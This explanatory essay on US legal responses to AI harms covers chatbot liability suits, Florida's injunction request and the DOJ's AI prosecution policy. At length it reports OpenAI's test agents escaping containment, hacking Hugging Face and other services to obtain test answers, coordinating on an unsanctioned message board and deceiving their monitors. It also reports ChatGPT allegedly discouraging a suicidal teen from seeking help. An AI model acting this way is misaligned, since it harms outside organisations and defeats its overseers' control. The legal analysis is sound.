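Such a system would make mistakes. Suppose a million people ask about guns or shootings in a year and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Reporting every flagged user to the police would seriously intrude on innocent people. Having ChatGPT decline the next question, or ask why the user wants to know, would be much less intrusive. Florida's negligence claim would be stronger if the state identified a modest precaution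 of this kind and showed that it would have worked on Ikner.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the meaning of a product

Under product liability, Florida might not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. Florida's Supreme Court has also allowed bystanders to bring such claims since 1976, so the victims need not have used the chatbot. But the claim requires a product, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents.

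The leading ruling on chatbots also comes from Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had become deeply attached to one of its characters. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

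The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech. The free-speech group FIRE supported an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway's reasoning is open to question, because people use chatbots to receive ideas and information, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers. Even if the First Amendment covers chatbot output, it would not defeat every claim against a chatbot company, just as it did not protect the publisher of the murder manual.

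No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The ruling shows that a grieving parent can get past a motion to dismiss, but it does not bind Florida's state courts, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

The design argument also fits the Florida State shooting less well than it fitted Setzer's death. Ikner was an adult, so age checks would not have stopped him, and much of what Florida alleges about his conversations concerns the information ChatGPT gave him. The argument is stronger for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT continued to discuss suicide with him, presented itself as a confidant and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. Florida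 attributes this to a design that favours agreement and long conversations.

Chabba's widow has brought her own federal suit over the shooting. It raises the same issues more directly because she can claim for her own loss. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in that case, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Her case might resolve the speech question before Florida's does. Section 230 is a weaker defence for OpenAI because ChatGPT composed the answers itself.

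### Other states' cases against chatbot companies

Other states have chosen claims that do not require proof that a chatbot caused a death. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, mainly under the state's consumer protection law, over the service's dangers to children. Like Florida, Kentucky can rely on what the company told parents and how the company treated young users.

Later that year, Pennsylvania brought a narrower case against Character.AI under the law on medical licensing, alleging that one of the company's characters had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. A state can win such a case without showing that the advice was bad or that a patient suffered, because posing as a doctor without a licence is itself the violation. However, users create many of Character.AI's characters, and the company tells them that the characters are fictional, so the court may have to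 decide who was posing as a doctor. The remedy would also be limited, since a company could comply by preventing its chatbots from claiming medical qualifications and change nothing else.

In August 2026, Alabama investigated a different kind of harm when it subpoenaed OpenAI about the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida soon brought the same incident into its own case.

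### The request to stop new models

On 28 September 2026, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would apply while the case continued. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting its safety. OpenAI would also have to make ChatGPT less human-like, including in its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations.

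The complaint had asked for orders on children's data, misleading claims and unlawful business practices in general, but had not specifically requested a halt to new models. Florida justified adding that request by citing incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems or evaded their restraints. It can link these incidents to its original case because the complaint describes selling a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as an unfair practice. However, hacked companies are very different victims from the children and consumers the suit set out to protect.

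Florida also quoted OpenAI's leaders against them. Altman had publicly supported slowing down AI development, and Florida said in its motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But someone can support a slowdown for the whole industry without agreeing to one that applies only to their own company. OpenAI said in a statement that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (quoted in Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

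When Florida filed the motion, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with new containment measures, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause shows that a halt is technically possible. OpenAI can also cite it as evidence that the company can manage the risk itself, and Florida can answer that a company that stops voluntarily can start again whenever it likes. On 18 November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed both the suit and the motion as under deliberation, so the latest reported ruling is the September one that returned the case to the state court.

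### Whether a court can supervise model development

A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the claimant is likely to win, faces harm that money cannot repair and seeks an order that serves the public interest. These conditions are easiest to meet when the danger is specific. In April 2026, a woman told a California court that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing about three weeks later, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. OpenAI knew which account the order covered, and anyone could check whether it had complied.

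Harm from a model that does not yet exist is much harder to prove. When a man asked a federal court to bar OpenAI from Hawaii, the company argued that possible future harms were not an injury and that an injunction would not cure them, according to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025). Florida has a stronger case than he did, because the state is a public enforcer and can cite incidents that have already happened. It would still need to show that the next model is likely to cause serious harm and that independent guardrails would prevent it.

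An injunction also has to be clear enough for the defendant to obey. A judge would have to decide whether an update to an existing model counts as a new model, who counts as independent of OpenAI, and how safe a model must be. The answers could change several times during a single lawsuit. Shavell's objection that regulators may not know the size of a risk applies more strongly to a county judge, who has no technical staff and relies on what the two parties present.

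Courts can get expert help, however. When Microsoft settled the US government's antitrust case in the early 2000s, the court's order set up a committee of three software experts, who had access to the company's source code and checked for years whether it was complying. A court could appoint similar experts to inspect OpenAI's tests before a new model went into training. But the judge in the Microsoft case had a settlement and findings from a long trial, while Florida is asking for an order at the start of its case. An unsure judge could grant the requests on children's data and misleading claims, which are much closer to what courts usually order, and decide the request on model development after a trial.

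On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They seek a broader halt that would block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

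Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a prediction about future systems does not prove that today's development breaks the law. Unlike Florida, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, as California's main unfair competition statute requires of private claimants. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting its resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits' spending on AI risks may qualify.

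Suing five companies at once partly answers OpenAI's complaint that it is being singled out. A court order would still not bind developers outside the case, including those in China, and the judge would have to supervise five research programmes instead of one.

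## Hacking without a human hacker: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the Florida case, a man allegedly committed the killings, and the dispute is over OpenAI's share of the responsibility. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken into another company's computers. There is no public evidence that anyone told them to. A person who did the same would probably face criminal charges, but *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

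### What OpenAI disclosed

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that someone had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

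METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

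Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their own models had hacked outside organisations. One of OpenAI's agents had also entered an Australian Medicare portal.

### The elements of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, protects almost any computer connected to the internet. The offences most relevant to Hugging Face differ in the mental state they require.

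| Offence | Prohibited act | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access |
| Computer fraud | Accessing a computer without authorisation to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
| Damage by code | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intent to cause damage |
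| Reckless damage | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intentional access; none for the damage |

The agents plainly gained access to Hugging Face's systems without authorisation. Lawfare explains that in 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that a person does not commit a crime merely by using an authorised account for an improper purpose. That ruling would not help OpenAI, because Hugging Face had never given the agents permission to enter.

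The prosecutor's difficulty is proving the defendant's mental state. Under the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's guide for its prosecutors, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". The defendant must have known these facts at the time of the access, so learning about the intrusion a week later is not enough.

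In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity, an AI search company, from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers, as the lawyer Zefang Wu describes. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, there was little doubt about intention, because Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon. The companies disagreed about whether a customer's permission was enough without Amazon's. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard arguments that June. A ruling on permission would do little to settle the Hugging Face case, where nobody had given any.

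### The agents, the engineers and the company

Prosecutors cannot charge the agents, because software is not a legal person. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a later lawsuit that cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an engineer had written that in an email during the attack, a jury could infer a guilty mind. The same words from a model are evidence of what it could recognise, but the prosecutor would still need a person who knew what was happening.

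The engineers started the tests and reduced the safeguards. But no public evidence shows that any of them knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not identify its models as the intruders until days after Hugging Face announced the breach. An engineer who recognised the intrusion as it happened and kept the agents running would be in a much worse legal position.

A company's guilt depends on the people who work for it, and an AI agent does not legally count as one of them, even though it is called an agent. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. OpenAI may therefore have gained access through its tool, but prosecutors would still have to prove that its staff had the required intent.

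Even if a court let prosecutors combine what several employees knew, that combined knowledge might not be enough. Perhaps one team knew that agents had escaped from earlier tests and another knew that a new test was starting. Together, those facts might show only that the company was aware something could go wrong.

### Whether recklessness would be enough

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, a firm that advises companies on hacking law. Their *AI Gone Rogue* suggests that a prosecutor could bring a case for reckless damage by arguing that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk when it told a highly capable model to exploit software, disabled safeguards and left an indirect link to the internet.

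The wording of the offence makes this argument harder to make, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access must be intentional. Suppose a man deliberately enters a hospital's network without permission, just to look around, and recklessly crashes it. He commits the offence because he meant to get in. OpenAI may instead have been reckless about whether its agents would get into anyone's network at all, which is recklessness about the access rather than the damage.

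Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not intended the damage and could not control the program after releasing it. The case shows that a person can commit a hacking offence through software that acts without further instructions. But Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI says its engineers were trying to contain their agents.

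The lawyers' other example is a civil suit against Porsche over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. The court found that the customer had adequately alleged intent, but Porsche had meant to send the update to the car. In both cases, the defendant intended to reach the victim's computer.

### Paul Ohm's substitution

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for accountability at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on OpenAI's summer incidents would make it read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) contrasts this with the view of Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under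 the current statute.

The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing intent, because an employee has a mind and the law attributes the employee's intentions to the company. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm acknowledged at the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, and recommended civil liability, including strict liability for developers.

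Still, a company that gives a task to 700 people is liable for crimes they commit in doing it, subject to the usual rules on corporate guilt, while the same conduct by 700 agents may involve no crime. Replacing staff with software would then reduce a company's exposure to criminal law, even if the software was just as likely to cause harm.

Other former prosecutors disagree about how broadly the law applies. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no one had filed criminal charges against OpenAI by mid-October.

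### Knowing a risk and knowing of an intrusion

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that companies can plead ignorance only once. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju told Johnson, another hack would be at least "knowing". This argument is a reasonable answer to a company that says it had no idea its agents could break into other systems, but it does not show that the company knew they were breaking into a particular system.

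Suppose each test has a 1% chance of ending in a break-in. A company that runs 100 tests has about a 63% chance of at least one break-in, and after 500 tests the chance is over 99%. Before starting the 500 tests, its managers could be practically certain that a break-in would occur, but they would not know in which test or against which victim. Judges would have to decide whether certainty about the whole programme counts as knowledge of one break-in. Even if it did, most of the relevant offences require intentional access, and the company would still be trying to prevent break-ins.

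Repeated incidents are better evidence of recklessness or negligence. The lawsuit that quotes the agents' reasoning also alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. It alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, and that the agents began their attempts on Hugging Face on 10 July. If that account is accurate, OpenAI had reason to doubt its containment before the attack. How much its managers knew, and what they did during those two days, would matter more in court than the number of later incidents.

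A prosecutor might be able to rely on wilful blindness if, for example, a manager turned off an alert to avoid learning about an attack, but not if the manager turned it off because it kept producing false alarms.

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for damage or loss, so Hugging Face could have sued without waiting for a prosecutor. It would have faced a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor, but it would still have had to prove a violation of the Act, including the required mental state. The Act also bars suits under that provision for negligent software design, which is the most natural description of what OpenAI did wrong.

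An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees plausible grounds for arguing that OpenAI should have built a stronger test environment and monitored it better. Causation is simpler than in the Florida shooting because no human criminal came between OpenAI's tests and the harm. The earlier escapes would also help show that the harm was foreseeable.

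The type of loss Hugging Face suffered could be a greater obstacle. California courts often refuse damages for negligence when the claimant has lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to reject claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would argue that the agents had interfered with its own systems, while OpenAI might describe the cost of investigating and securing those systems as purely economic. Even a successful claim would compensate Hugging Face only for the harm it suffered, which may be small compared with what 700 agents could have done elsewhere.

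Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime but said the company lacked the resources for a lawsuit. He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. Such a private agreement could be worth more to Hugging Face than a judgment, but it would leave other companies without a ruling on how carefully they must test their agents.

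### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST stepped in because the obvious claimant was doing nothing. The suit argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

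LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone or something else to access it, without permission. The words about causing access make it easier to connect the agents' acts to OpenAI than it is under the federal offences. But that law gives a right to sue mainly to the owner of the computer or data, so LASST brings its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that violate other laws.

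That choice creates a problem of standing, the right to bring the case. Like the nonprofits that want to halt the development of advanced models, LASST may be able to show a loss by pointing to diverted resources. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. Time spent preparing the lawsuit would not count. OpenAI can question whether the briefings were a loss caused by the hack or part of the group's ordinary work.

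The suit also uses a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant must still prove its case. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its software and argue that nobody at the company knowingly caused it to enter Hugging Face.

LASST answers that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. A judge would have to decide whether running the tests with that knowledge counts as "knowingly" causing access. If it does, California law would cover conduct that federal hacking law may miss.

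LASST wants injunctions and legal fees but no damages. One proposed order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. This largely repeats existing law, including the word "knowingly", so another accidental escape might not breach the order. An order requiring specific containment measures would give OpenAI a clearer duty and be easier for a court to enforce.

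### California's inquiry becomes a lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. He says OpenAI tested its technology without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

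Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI lost him money or that it intended to hack anyone. Part of his case concerns what the company told the public about safety, a common subject of consumer protection law. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference is useful evidence, but it would prove deception only if OpenAI's statements led people to believe that the public list was complete or that its controls worked better than they did.

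The state can ask for $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted misleading statements or the people who received them. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual marketing communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $302 million.

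California's nuisance claim may be stronger than Florida's. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state did not have to show that the companies knew which children the paint would poison. Knowledge of a general danger could therefore be enough for Bonta's nuisance claim, though it fits hacking law badly. OpenAI can answer that it was trying to contain its agents, whereas the paint companies encouraged the use that caused the harm.

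Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from its practices and make binding changes to them. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. If those improvements work, a judge may ask what an order would add, apart from stopping OpenAI from reversing them.

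Alabama, Montana and other states have also demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection law. These laws mainly target companies that mislead or cheat customers, so they are poorly suited to investigating how a company lost control of its software. The states used consumer protection law partly because their newer AI laws gave them no better way to get the information.

### Why state AI laws did not require a report

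California, New York and Illinois have AI transparency laws that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Newsroom America summarises these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or in which a model's deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and exposed five datasets, which put it far below both numerical thresholds.

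The category for deception fits the facts better. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. But a regulator would also have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, and *MIT Technology Review* concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident.

Earlier, in May, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and RubyGems, a service for programmers, to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed these incidents only after outside researchers had found them. A duty to report smaller intrusions could have alerted regulators before July. It would also have left a dated record of what the company knew, evidence that a prosecutor or claimant now lacks.

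In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required wider incident reporting, annual audits and a way to shut models down. The legislature later passed a narrower law, SB 53. Among the three states, only Illinois will require annual outside audits, starting in 2028. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but limited their access and kept the final say over what they could publish.

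If a lower threshold required developers to report every time an agent exceeded its instructions, regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important ones. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring a report for every failed test.

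### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators criminally and civilly liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would also be criminally and civilly liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack.

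The standard for operators is ambiguous. In Mills's description, the operator has to know that it is running the agent, and the agent has to act recklessly. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage. OpenAI would probably meet the first standard, since it knew it was running the agents, but it could contest the second for the same reasons it could contest a charge today. The first standard would also require a court to decide what recklessness means for software.

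The developer standard changes the law more clearly. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny having reason to know about them. The outcome of a trial would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence case. That approach would solve the problem of intent, but it could send people to prison for failing to meet a standard that nobody has yet defined. Murphy has said executives could face jail. Legislators could weaken the objection to prison by reserving it for recklessness and using negligence only for civil claims.

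The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers, which matters when a victim does not want to sue. Hawley compared agents to other products and argued that people who make them recklessly should pay for the consequences, such as the shutdown of a hospital emergency room or a bank.

At the September hearing, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating, and Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive. The effect on innovation would depend on how courts interpreted "reasonable safeguards". A requirement to isolate tests properly might delay a model by days or weeks. Vague criminal liability could discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities at all, though such tests are one of the main ways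 to discover those abilities before release.

Bailey raises a different objection, which is that the bill would write AI agents into the statute when hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. The International Center for Law & Economics argues more broadly, in its commentary on the Perplexity dispute, that the general principles of property and contract are preferable to "bespoke but brittle rules". But those principles work only if someone brings a case, and the victim of the best-known AI hack has declined to. A technology-neutral alternative would make it an offence to recklessly release any software that breaks into other people's computers. This would cover a badly designed computer worm as well as an AI agent, though it might also expose security researchers who handle dangerous code to prosecution.

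Ohm prefers strict liability for developers, which would avoid arguments about intent and reasonable care but would encourage precautions only if victims claimed their losses. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a separate House proposal, would remove some obstacles to third-party lawsuits against AI developers, according to journalist Nicholas Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

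Hawley's office announced the Senate bill on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the same day that the senators had introduced it. The bill is separate from Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, which he introduced on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack. Even if Congress passes the Hawley–Murphy bill, prosecutors could not use its new offences against OpenAI for what its agents did in July.

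## The US Justice Department's decision to prosecute but not regulate

Senators Hawley and Murphy want new offences for AI agents, but Attorney General Todd Blanche, who is in charge of federal prosecutions, thinks the country already has the laws it needs. "We're prosecutors, not regulators," he says of his department's role. Between September and December 2026, the Justice Department turned that position into a policy. It will charge people and companies that use AI to commit crimes but will not set safety standards for the technology.

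### How the policy took shape

On 15 September, Attorney General Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, but that he did not see regulating AI as its role, Reuters reports. Blanche, once President Trump's criminal defence lawyer, had become attorney general in August. Other officials wanted legislation, and 26 attorneys general asked Congress on 24 September for a framework on AI.

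Blanche still opposed new AI laws after AI agents targeted US government websites. *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't need it." *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws* (Bacall, 2026) reports that he said on 27 September that existing laws gave prosecutors the tools to go after bad actors.

On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. An executive order also directed prosecutors to pursue crimes that people commit with its help. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

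The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main link to the White House group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its targets are foreign governments and the hackers they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct (J News Network, 2026, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force*).

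Most of those targets misuse AI on purpose. A company that loses control of its own agents, as OpenAI did, fits the list less clearly. But Stephen Weiss, who leads the task force with Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, also said the department should ensure that companies have "vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended". Checking such controls before anyone commits a crime is usually a regulator's job.

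The department also has an older AI Litigation Task Force. Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, launched it in January 2026 to carry out Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Bondi's memorandum to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's view that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The department therefore declines to regulate AI and goes to court to stop some states from regulating it, as it did when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

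### What counts as a crime under the December memorandum

On 3 December, Blanche sent a nine-page memorandum to the heads of the department's divisions and to every US attorney. It sets out six principles for judging companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the memorandum's definition of SI comes from a statute on AI and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by humans. Despite the name, the guidance could apply to a bank's credit-scoring model as well as to the most advanced chatbot.

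The opening principle is "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense." A prosecutor still has to prove the prohibited act and the mental state, and unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself create criminal liability. This is consistent with the doubts about charging OpenAI over Hugging Face.

Companies also cannot escape liability by delegating a task to AI. A manager who tells an AI agent to falsify invoices is in the same legal position as one who gives that order to a clerk. Wilful blindness can also stand in for knowledge, if the offence allows it.

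A footnote reminds prosecutors that they can also use civil law, including the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly overcharges it, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Suppose a hospital's billing agent charges Medicare for treatments that nobody received. If managers ignored repeated signs of this, the department might win a civil case even if it could not prove that anyone intended fraud.

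### How prosecutors judge a compliance programme

The Justice Department does not have to charge a company, even if it can prove that the company committed a crime. Prosecutors also consider the company's compliance programme, meaning the training, controls and monitoring it uses to prevent and detect crime. Under the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), they assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide whether to bring charges. A company can therefore strengthen its case against being charged by fixing its controls after an incident.

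The department added AI to these evaluations in September 2024, before Blanche took office, when it told prosecutors to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of the technology it used. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Criminal Division, gave the example of false approvals and documents generated by AI, as Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* reports. The 2026 memorandum supplements that guidance and keeps the department's three general questions about any programme: whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice.

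Under the memorandum, a poor compliance programme does not usually prove a crime, because a prosecutor can find that a company's controls were deficient without establishing that anyone had a guilty mind. There are a few exceptions. The Bank Secrecy Act, for example, requires banks to run programmes against money laundering, so a bad programme can itself be a violation.

A crime does not prove that a company's compliance programme was poor. Smalley quotes the memorandum as allowing credit for a sensible programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Finding a problem in time to fix and report it is strong evidence that the programme worked. Prosecutors will also consider whether the company's leaders appear to understand the risks of its AI and have responded with suitable controls.

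This credit gives companies a reason to look for problems, but only if they could face a charge. If a company's AI agent causes harm without any employee committing a crime, federal prosecutors would have no charge to bargain with, though the company's poor controls might matter a great deal in a negligence suit.

### Limits on an agent's authority

When a company has delegated work to AI, prosecutors will ask what the company allowed the system to do, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were reasonable for the risks. An agent that drafts replies for an employee to approve needs less supervision than one that can move money. According to the memorandum, technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a programme is effective.

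There are good reasons for that position. Permissions determine which files and accounts an agent can reach, but an agent can misuse a file it is allowed to open. An instruction to obey the law helps only if the agent recognises the legal problem and follows the instruction. A company would have a better case if it had tested the agent on realistic tasks, capped its spending and given a named employee the power to stop it.

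When the guidance came out, Weiss similarly encouraged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing", according to the Department of Justice. The memorandum requires none of these measures, and a small company with a low-risk agent could reasonably do less than a bank.

### The choice to keep no data

Prosecutors will also ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI system did. Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight. The company's email and purchasing systems would probably show what happened. To find out why, an investigator would also need the agent's instructions, any warnings it produced and a log of its steps.

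Some companies arrange for "zero data retention", which means that an AI provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them, with certain exceptions. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine whether choices like this are reasonable, given the risks of the work and whether the company kept other evidence. They may ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, including other companies' systems, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

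A company can have honest reasons to choose zero data retention, such as protecting a hospital's patient records or a law firm's client secrets. Privacy laws may also discourage companies from storing more personal data than they need. Robinson considers how to treat such choices an open question. The provider could keep nothing while the company stores a protected log on its own systems, but the company would then have to secure that log against theft.

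Missing records can help a guilty company because prosecutors have the burden of proof. If nobody can show that a manager told an agent to break the law, the manager may escape conviction. The memorandum partly offsets this advantage by letting prosecutors treat poor records as a weakness in the compliance programme. But that matters only if they can prove a crime from other evidence, so a company that expects its own records to be the only proof still has a reason not to keep them.

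### Example: an unlawful trade overnight

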